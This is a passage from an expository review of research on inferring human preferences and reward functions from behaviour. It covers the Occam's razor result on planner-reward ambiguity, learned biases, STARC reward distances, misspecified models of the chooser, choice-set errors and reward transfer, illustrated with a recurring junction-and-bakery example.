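Mindermann and Armstrong support that step by pointing out how much a reasonable pair has to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Unlike a degenerate pair, a reasonable pair has to include how much of each price was a mistake. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and people, and nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes, despite a very long search.

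These are good reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might well use something like desires and mistakes, so the fifth step is still open. Even if that step is false, the observer would be relying on the true reward having a slightly shorter description than its opposite, and which of the two is shorter could depend on the language used to describe them.

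One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. We could split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws that dictate exactly the events that happened, yet this doesn't stop physicists from finding better laws. Part of the answer is that a bad split does little harm if we only want predictions, since every row of the table predicts the same left turn. But in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong describes attributing preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better, and the rows have very different implications for what would satisfy them.

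Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers measures that also count a program's running time. The planner that ignores its reward still counts as simple, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Asking for a simple reward or a simple planner doesn't help either, because one half of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring both halves to be equally complicated would exclude these three pairs, but not mixtures that use different pairs in different situations.

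### What people assume about each other

When a stranger trips over a kerb, we assume they didn't mean to. Mindermann and Armstrong call the beliefs behind such judgments *normative assumptions*, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't establish these assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

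A machine might need only a few labelled examples to start inferring a person's reward function. *Learning human preferences* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label some examples, such as a case of bias, and the machine can then make sense of psychology papers and novels. Without the labels, what people write is only more behaviour. If a politician says "I care about the poor", that may show only that the politician says such things.

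In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too closely mixed for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a preference, and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. A machine that learned from a few labelled biases might then make mistakes on unlabelled cases.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) takes a more hopeful view. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having met the cousin. We can make such predictions because people value many things for their consequences. On this account, an outcome's value is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If having flu is 100 units worse than not having it, and someone thinks a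 vaccine cuts their risk from 20 to 5 per cent, being vaccinated is worth 15 units to them.

An observer can use this structure to infer values that never show up in behaviour. But the method assumes that people's values follow from what they want and believe, which is an assumption about the planner. The observer couldn't use it to determine which of our person's turns are habits.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the person turns left but is pleased when a robot turns right, at least one of these responses must involve something other than their taste in shops. The observer still has to decide which response to trust, since people may, for example, approve of salads because they want to seem healthy.

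### Looking inside the chooser

The theorem is about behaviour, so evidence about how someone reaches a decision might help. Another appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he is so confident.

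Suppose we could read the program in Alice's head. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Both versions call in the same situation, but reading the program would show us whether she wants to win or lose, provided that a label such as "chance of winning" means what it seems to mean.

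In *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, Armstrong argues that even a full wiring diagram of a brain doesn't determine which part to call "preferences". We could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or call almost everything the "action selector", which again gives us the planner that ignores its reward. We can narrow the options by adding assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. A brain scan could then show which parts fit these assumptions, but it couldn't confirm the assumptions themselves.

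### Learning the biases from examples

Another response is to assume either that people are good at what they do or that we know what they want in some tasks, and then learn the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested both versions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which isn't enough by itself because someone who always picks the worst option also plans consistently.

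Experimenters can sometimes set up a task so that they know exactly what a participant wants. On the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility.

Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One kind of person planned perfectly, and the other five were biased. Of those five, two discounted the future in a way that led to temptation, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where each move would lead, and one was underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

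The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, using 8,000 examples of behaviour. When they knew the rewards for 7,000 of the examples, they trained the network on those and then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. When they knew none, they first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by following it.

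| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | −3.9% or 2.6%, depending on the training method |

We would expect the last row from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. One of these unaided networks predicted behaviour best. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the same method with the near-perfect start. But the reward it inferred was almost worthless as a guide to what the person wanted.

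Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural network was not very good at planning. For people who chose perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent, while the learned planners scored about 87 per cent. The exact algorithm also did better for every biased person without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased person may still end up on the best square, and knowing that square may be enough to score well. The exact algorithm could fail badly when choices were noisy, scoring only 8.7 per cent for noisy people who otherwise chose perfectly.

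The paper concludes that observers need an approach between assuming a specific bias and learning everything from data. Its tests used only simulated people, most of them close to optimal, so they can't show whether real people's biases are regular enough to learn this way.

On the AXRP podcast, Rohin Shah explains why assuming softmax choice is a poor substitute for knowing the bias. An observer who assumes softmax choice treats mistakes as random, so they would have to explain our person's habit as the same random mistake every morning. They will find it much easier to believe that the person likes turning left.

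### Mistakes that reveal more

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more from that person's choices than from a perfect chooser's. Suppose the left-hand road leads to a bakery worth either 1 or −1 in total, and the observer wants to know which. The right-hand road leads to a walk home worth 10, or 9 at the junction after discounting. A perfect chooser turns right in both cases, so the choice doesn't reveal the bakery's value. A short-sighted person considers only the next step, and turning right brings no immediate reward, so this person turns left if the bakery is worth 1 and right if it is worth −1.

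The same left turn misleads an observer who assumes perfect choice. That observer will conclude that the bakery is worth at least 9.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this more generally by changing one part of the standard planning equation at a time. For instance, they gave simulated people a short planning horizon, too much optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. They then calculated how much an observer who knew the bias exactly could learn about the reward.

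In 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible rewards each, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect choice did, given enough data. Optimism revealed the most. In a separate grid test, a perfect planner standing near a hole backed away from it whatever the rewards were, while an optimist took the risk and headed for the larger reward.

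A simulated driving task gave a similar result. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged. Watching the three-step planners gave the observer about half the information needed to identify which of four rewards they had, while watching the seven-step planners gave almost none.

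Chan and colleagues prove that, in some environments, perfect choices reveal nothing about the reward, while choices made with a certain kind of error identify it completely. Softmax choices can also identify the reward completely in such cases.

An observer gets these gains only by already knowing how the person errs. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as softmax choosers, the inferences could be worse than if the behaviour had been ignored altogether. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the softmax assumption, though benefiting from the extra information required a precise model. They also suggest asking people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the observer can choose the bias and doesn't have to discover it.

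### Choosers who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they are new to a task, and these mistakes change over time. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana. If both actions are equally likely to give either fruit, an experienced softmax chooser picks each action equally often, whichever fruit they prefer. A beginner who has just received an apple will tend to repeat the action if they prefer apples and switch if they prefer bananas, so an observer can learn about their preference from whether they switch.

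Watching a beginner can even reveal potential shaping. Giles and Chan tested four rewards that differed only by shaping. The observer learned nothing about which reward was the true one from 500 walks by an experienced softmax chooser, but became almost certain after watching a learner with fairly low noise. At our junction, for example, a newcomer who loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it may go back several times before connecting the unpleasant walk home with the turn that led to it. Someone who doesn't care about the café has no such reason to return.

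The observer has to know that the person is learning. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, observers who got this wrong ended up giving the true reward a probability barely above the 4 per cent they started with. In the same grid, learners revealed more than experienced choosers when both were very noisy, but less when both were more precise.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing exactly how the person learns. The learner sees the reward for each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions. The learner's regret is now the total reward they would have received so far by always repeating the best action, minus the total they did receive. If turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0, regret is the number of times the learner has turned right.

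A *no-regret* learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Somebody who mistakenly turned right on 10 of the first 100 mornings and 100 of the first 10,000 would fit this pattern. The assumption is only that serious mistakes become rare, whatever their cause. It rules out the perverse planner from the table, who would have regret every morning, but not someone who wants nothing, because no choice would give them any regret.

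An observer of a no-regret learner can find the best action by guessing each day that the action the learner took the day before has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. Someone who acted on these guesses would copy the learner one day late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copier's total regret is at most the learner's plus 1, because on the first day there is no earlier action to copy. The copier's average regret therefore shrinks to zero too. With more than one state, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, which adds at most 1 to the total regret for each state.

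The observer can't be sure of finding the reward itself. Suppose the person turns left every morning. They have no regret whether left is worth 1 and right 0, or both are worth 0.5. Plotted as points, these two rewards are about 0.71 apart, so any guess is at least 0.35 from one of them. The person's behaviour is the same under both, so for at least one of the two rewards, the average error stays at 0.35 or more however long the observer watches. This is the familiar ambiguity of perfect choice, since a perfect chooser is also a no-regret learner.

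The observer can do better if the learner makes softmax choices based on their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates improve fast enough. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and treats those frequencies as if they came from an experienced softmax chooser. The observer must know the temperature. They must also fix the sum of the rewards, because softmax choices depend only on the differences between rewards.

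Suppose a newcomer has no preference for the first 100 mornings, then learns that left is worth 1 more than right. With a temperature of 1, they turn left half the time at first and 73.1 per cent of the time afterwards. Over the first 200 mornings, the observer sees them turn left 61.6 per cent of the time on average, and so estimates a difference of only 0.47. The estimate rises to 0.89 after 1,000 mornings and 0.99 after 10,000, because the first 100 mornings make up a smaller share of the data.

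Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the learner's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks. The guarantee starts once the learner has tried every action, and it is weaker when some actions are rare. For a no-regret learner, they could prove only that the observer is guaranteed to find the best action. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this also holds for a softmax learner.

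## How much harm do leftover ambiguity and a wrong model of the chooser do?

An observer of a no-regret learner can find the best action without finding the reward. That is enough if they only want a robot to run errands at the same junction. Leftover ambiguity does harm only when two rewards that fit the behaviour would lead the robot to act differently.

Skalse and Abate use the term *ambiguity tolerance* for cases where the leftover ambiguity does no harm. They consider using the reward to find the best policies and to rank all policies from best to worst, both in the environment where the observer learned it. The ranking matters because a robot's training may stop before it reaches the best policy.

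| How the person chooses | Best policies | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, valuing each place as if they will choose perfectly from then on | determined | determined |
| Softmax, with a bonus for varied choices | determined | determined |
| Perfectly, sometimes taking each of the best actions | determined | not determined |
| Perfectly, but never taking some equally good actions | not determined | not determined |

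The third row has an exception for environments with one state and two actions. With three places to go, a perfect chooser who always picks the bakery doesn't reveal whether they prefer the library or the café. If training produces one robot that goes to the library and another that goes to the café, the observer can't tell which is better. In the last row, the observer can't exclude a constant reward, and a robot that maximises a constant reward may turn right even if the person strongly prefers left.

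Some kinds of data leave harmful ambiguity even when the environment stays the same. If a task can end, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that people's comparisons of short clips may not reveal such a constant. Suppose a robot should get −1 for every step until it reaches home. If we add 2 to every step, comparisons of equally long clips come out the same, but the robot now gets +1 per step, so its best policy is never to go home.

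### A slightly different town

The guarantees in the table no longer hold if the environment changes. Suppose again that the left-hand road floods one day in ten and sends walkers to the café. One person gets 1 for turning left, wherever they end up. Another gets 190 if the flood sends them to the café and −20 if they reach the bakery. A left turn is worth 0.1 × 190 − 0.9 × 20 = 1 to the second person too, so both turn left equally often. Then the council digs a ditch, and the chance of a flood falls from 10 to 9 per cent. Turning left is still worth 1 to the first person, but it is now worth 0.09 × 190 − 0.91 × 20 = −1.1 to the second, who would do better to turn right, which is worth 0.

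A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Adding shaping with a potential of 200 at the café to the original reward makes turning right earn 180 and walking home from the café earn −200. With γ = 0.9, the −200 is discounted to −180 and the two cancel. With γ = 0.89, it is discounted to −178, which leaves 2, more than the 1 for turning left.

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function inferred from the behaviour of a perfect or softmax chooser is not guaranteed to give the correct optimal policies if the transition probabilities change, however slightly. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions make a difference in at least one state.

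These examples require people with rather odd tastes, and ruling out such people helps the observer. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the reward for turning left can't depend on the flood, and the theorem about transition probabilities no longer applies. But shaping can still cause errors on a new map, as it did when the council rerouted the right-hand road. Limits on the size of rewards also help. Suppose the observer knows that nothing happens at home and that every reward is between -5 and 5. Then no shaped version of the original reward can have a potential above 5 at the café, and lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 makes turning right at most 0.05 more attractive.

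### Measuring how wrong a reward is

To compare such errors, we need a distance between rewards. The obvious one is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose somebody goes to one of three places every day, and the bakery is worth 1 to them, the library 0.7 and the café 0. The table compares four rewards that an observer might infer.

| Inferred reward (bakery, library, café) | Ordinary distance | STARC distance | Greatest daily loss |
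|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 70, 0 | 120.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0, 0.3, 1 | 1.47 | 1 | 1 |

The first reward is by far the farthest from the true one by ordinary distance, although the two differ only in their unit. Opposite rewards can also be very close by this measure. Dividing both the true reward and the last one by a thousand would leave them only 0.0015 apart.

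Skalse and Abate use *STARC metrics* instead, short for "standardised reward comparison". The standard version has three steps. The first removes shaping and any movement of reward between an action's possible results. In this example, it subtracts the average, turning (1, 0.7, 0) into (0.43, 0.13, −0.57). The second divides the result by its length, which removes the unit. The third takes half the ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards, giving a number from 0 to 1. A constant reward becomes zero in the first step and is 0.5 away from every reward that isn't equivalent to it.

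The last column of the table shows the most the person could lose if a robot switched to a policy that is at least as good under the inferred reward. In the third row, the robot might switch from going to the bakery on 70 per cent of days and the library on the rest to going to the café every day. Both policies are worth 0.7 under the inferred reward, but the first has a true value of 0.91 and the second has a true value of 0. A robot that simply chose the best place under the inferred reward would do no harm, since that is still the bakery.

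Skalse and Abate prove that the greatest loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They also restate the transfer results in terms of this distance, showing that whatever the person wants, some two rewards that fit their behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment.

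### When the observer assumes the wrong model

Now suppose the observer assumes one behavioural model and the person follows another. The observer returns a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model *robust* to this mistake if four conditions hold:

1. Any reward the observer could return is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand.
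2. The person never behaves in a way that the assumed model rules out.
3. The observer would also have found an equivalent reward if the assumed model had been right.
4. The two models are different.

The third condition excludes models that succeed only because the person happens to avoid their blind spots.

Suppose the observer assumes the first kind of softmax choice in the earlier table, in which people make mistakes. Even if this is wrong, the observer can still infer the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Someone who makes a mistake on 26.9 per cent of mornings, whatever is at stake, meets this condition. The person who turns left out of habit doesn't, because their most frequent action is not the best one.

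With the same assumption, the observer can rank all policies correctly only if nothing but the temperature is wrong. Suppose the person who slips at a fixed rate also passes a second junction, where the better turn is worth 10 more than the other. They slip as often there as at the first junction, so the observer infers a difference of 1 at both. If a robot can take the better turn at only one junction, the observer can't tell which one matters more.

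People with a bonus for variety may not take the best action most often. Suppose the bakery is worth only 0.5 more than the café, and there are again two ways home from the café. With a temperature of 1, the two routes add 0.62 to the value of turning right, so the person turns left, towards the bakery, on only 47 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumes the person makes mistakes will conclude that turning right is better. An observer who assumes the bonus can misjudge its size and still get the full ranking right, but only if they make no other mistake.

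Assuming that a person always chooses perfectly leaves no margin for error in the model of the chooser, even if only the best policies matter. Under this assumption, each pattern of best actions corresponds to exactly one group of rewards with the same best policies. If the person's true choice model ever produces a different pattern than perfect choice would, the observer infers a reward from the wrong group.

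A nearly correct model of the chooser can still give a completely wrong reward. If turning left is worth 0.01 more than turning right, a softmax chooser with a temperature of 1 turns left on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and if it is worth 0.01 less, on 49.75 per cent. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred reward, which gives a STARC distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this problem. Considering only rewards above a minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make the numbers larger without making the person care more. However, the harm in this example is small, because STARC distances are relative to what is at stake and the person can lose at most 0.01.

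A wrong discount factor or a wrong map is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, for perfect and softmax choosers, even a tiny error in either leaves the observer with no guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5. Suppose a person with γ = 0.89 turns right on 73.1 per cent of mornings, and the observer assumes γ = 0.9. The observer correctly infers that turning right is worth 1 more than turning left. One reward function that fits gives 0 for turning left, −179 for turning right and 200 for walking home from the café, because −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1. But with the person's own discount factor, turning right under this reward function is worth −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1, so turning left is better.

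At this junction, a robot that plans with the same wrong discount factor does no harm, because the two errors cancel and it takes the turn that the person takes most often. The inferred reward causes problems when somebody corrects the discount factor or uses the reward elsewhere.

### Does a better model give a better reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They describe the reward by a set of parameters and assume that the data would uniquely determine them if the observer had the right model of the chooser. The observer picks the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, and the error in the model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which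 is 0 when two sets of choice probabilities match and grows as they move further apart.

Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there could be a person who is as close to the model as we like but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They prove this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record. For example, the person might depart from the model at a walking speed of 4.31 kilometres an hour but follow it at 4.32.

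The second theorem excludes people like this by requiring choice probabilities to be *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely. The expected squared error is then at most a constant times the model's average divergence in the states the person visits. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the requirement fails. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when the requirement holds, that data rarely determine a unique reward, and that distance between parameters has the same faults as ordinary distance.

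Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities causes only a small divergence. They and Skalse and Abate can both be right, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that lets a small error reverse the best choice. Suppose the walk home from the bakery is worth 1 to the person who enjoys only that walk, and the person's discount factor is 0.89 but the observer assumes 0.9. If the walk is the only unknown reward, the observer infers a value of 0.99, which is nearly right. If every reward is unknown, the observer can infer a reward function that reverses which turn is best, as in the example with −179 and 200.

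Each of their experiments also had only one unknown number. In three small grids, that number was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were short-sighted. In the computer game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged the physics or were still learning. In both settings, small errors in the model of the chooser led to small errors in the inferred reward.

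Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model improved. But the imitation also stood in for the human whose reward was being inferred, so every change was designed to bring the model closer to that human. Real modellers don't know in advance which changes will do that, and in simulations by Chan and colleagues, a wrong model could be worse than ignoring the behaviour.

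### Options the person never had

An observer who correctly models how a person chooses can still infer the wrong reward function if they are mistaken about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

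The researchers simulated this mistake in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another set. They tested five kinds of mistake, with 24 cases of each. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so it is negative when the robot did better.

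| Did the person have the best route? | Routes the robot thought they had | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and more | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7.

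The first two rows swap the real set of options with the assumed one. If the person would make the same choice from either set, the swap reverses the roles of the better-informed robot and the mistaken one, so the regret changes sign. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is exactly 0. A wrong belief about the options can even help, by making the robot more confident of something true.

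Disastrous errors occur when the person's choice was the worst of the options the observer had in mind. Suppose someone can go only to the café or the swimming pool, and chooses the café because they dislike the pool even more. If the observer thinks the options were the café, the library and the bakery, they will conclude that the café is the person's favourite, although it is the one the person likes least of those three. If the observer had also included the pool, they would at least have correctly learned that the person prefers the café to the pool.

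Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. That is sensible given these averages, but the peanut robot went wrong by assuming too many. The researchers also drew most of the option sets at random, although people's blind spots aren't random. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot thought they had also considered stopping elsewhere. The regret was 0.666, because the person took a long route through some lava that they could have avoided by never going to the goal.

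A mistake in the robot's assumptions is easy to detect when the person does something those assumptions rule out. The robot can then fall back on a safe default.

### Acting without knowing the reward

Sometimes an observer has to act before the reward is identified. For these cases, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring how much performance could be lost to the ambiguity in the intended use, then choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable reward in the feasible set. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for judging which of two policies the person would prefer, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

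Suppose an observer knows only that a trip to the bakery is worth between −1 and 3, compared with 0 for going straight home. The safest single estimate is 1, because it is never wrong by more than 2. A robot that relied on this estimate would go to the bakery and lose at most 1, while a robot that went home could lose 3.

Planning with the whole range can do better than relying on any one number. A robot that goes to the bakery with probability 0.75 has an expected loss, or regret, of at most 0.75, whether the trip is worth −1 or 3. A robot that maximizes its guaranteed reward, like the cautious planner in inverse reward design, would go home. The observer therefore has to decide whether to guard against the lowest reward or the largest regret.

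All these plans assume that the true reward is in the set, which may be false if the observer has the wrong behavioural model. If the observer watched a perfect chooser, the plans also need a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise the possible loss is unbounded.

If two rewards in the set are a STARC distance of 1 apart, any reward the observer picks is at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate's transfer results therefore apply to sophisticated rules for picking a reward as well as simple ones, unless the observer has more data or can exclude some rewards in advance.

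Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that passing the rank test for two environments doesn't guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to a new one when the observer has only a finite record of choices, since two environments can pass the test and still be nearly alike. They measure how different the environments are, and guarantee transfer to any environment if the observer has records from two people who share a reward and whose environments differ enough. With records from one person, they guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original.

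In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider one expert and one new environment, such as a driver on a test track and a city where a car will drive. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, that it is the same in both environments, and that the expert is a softmax chooser with a known discount factor. To get a single reward, they fix the average reward of some actions in each state, as economists do with an anchor.

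The simplest method is to estimate the reward from the track and then plan for the city as if the estimate were exact. Any error in solving the equations for the track then directly affects the plan for the city. Hao and colleagues solve both sets of equations together, which removes this effect except for terms that shrink faster than the error. Errors from the city data and from estimating how the track responds to the driver's actions remain. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

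That answer is correct only if the anchor is correct. Setting the reward for turning right to 0 caused the earlier mistake about the person who dislikes both shops, and neither method would correct that mistake.
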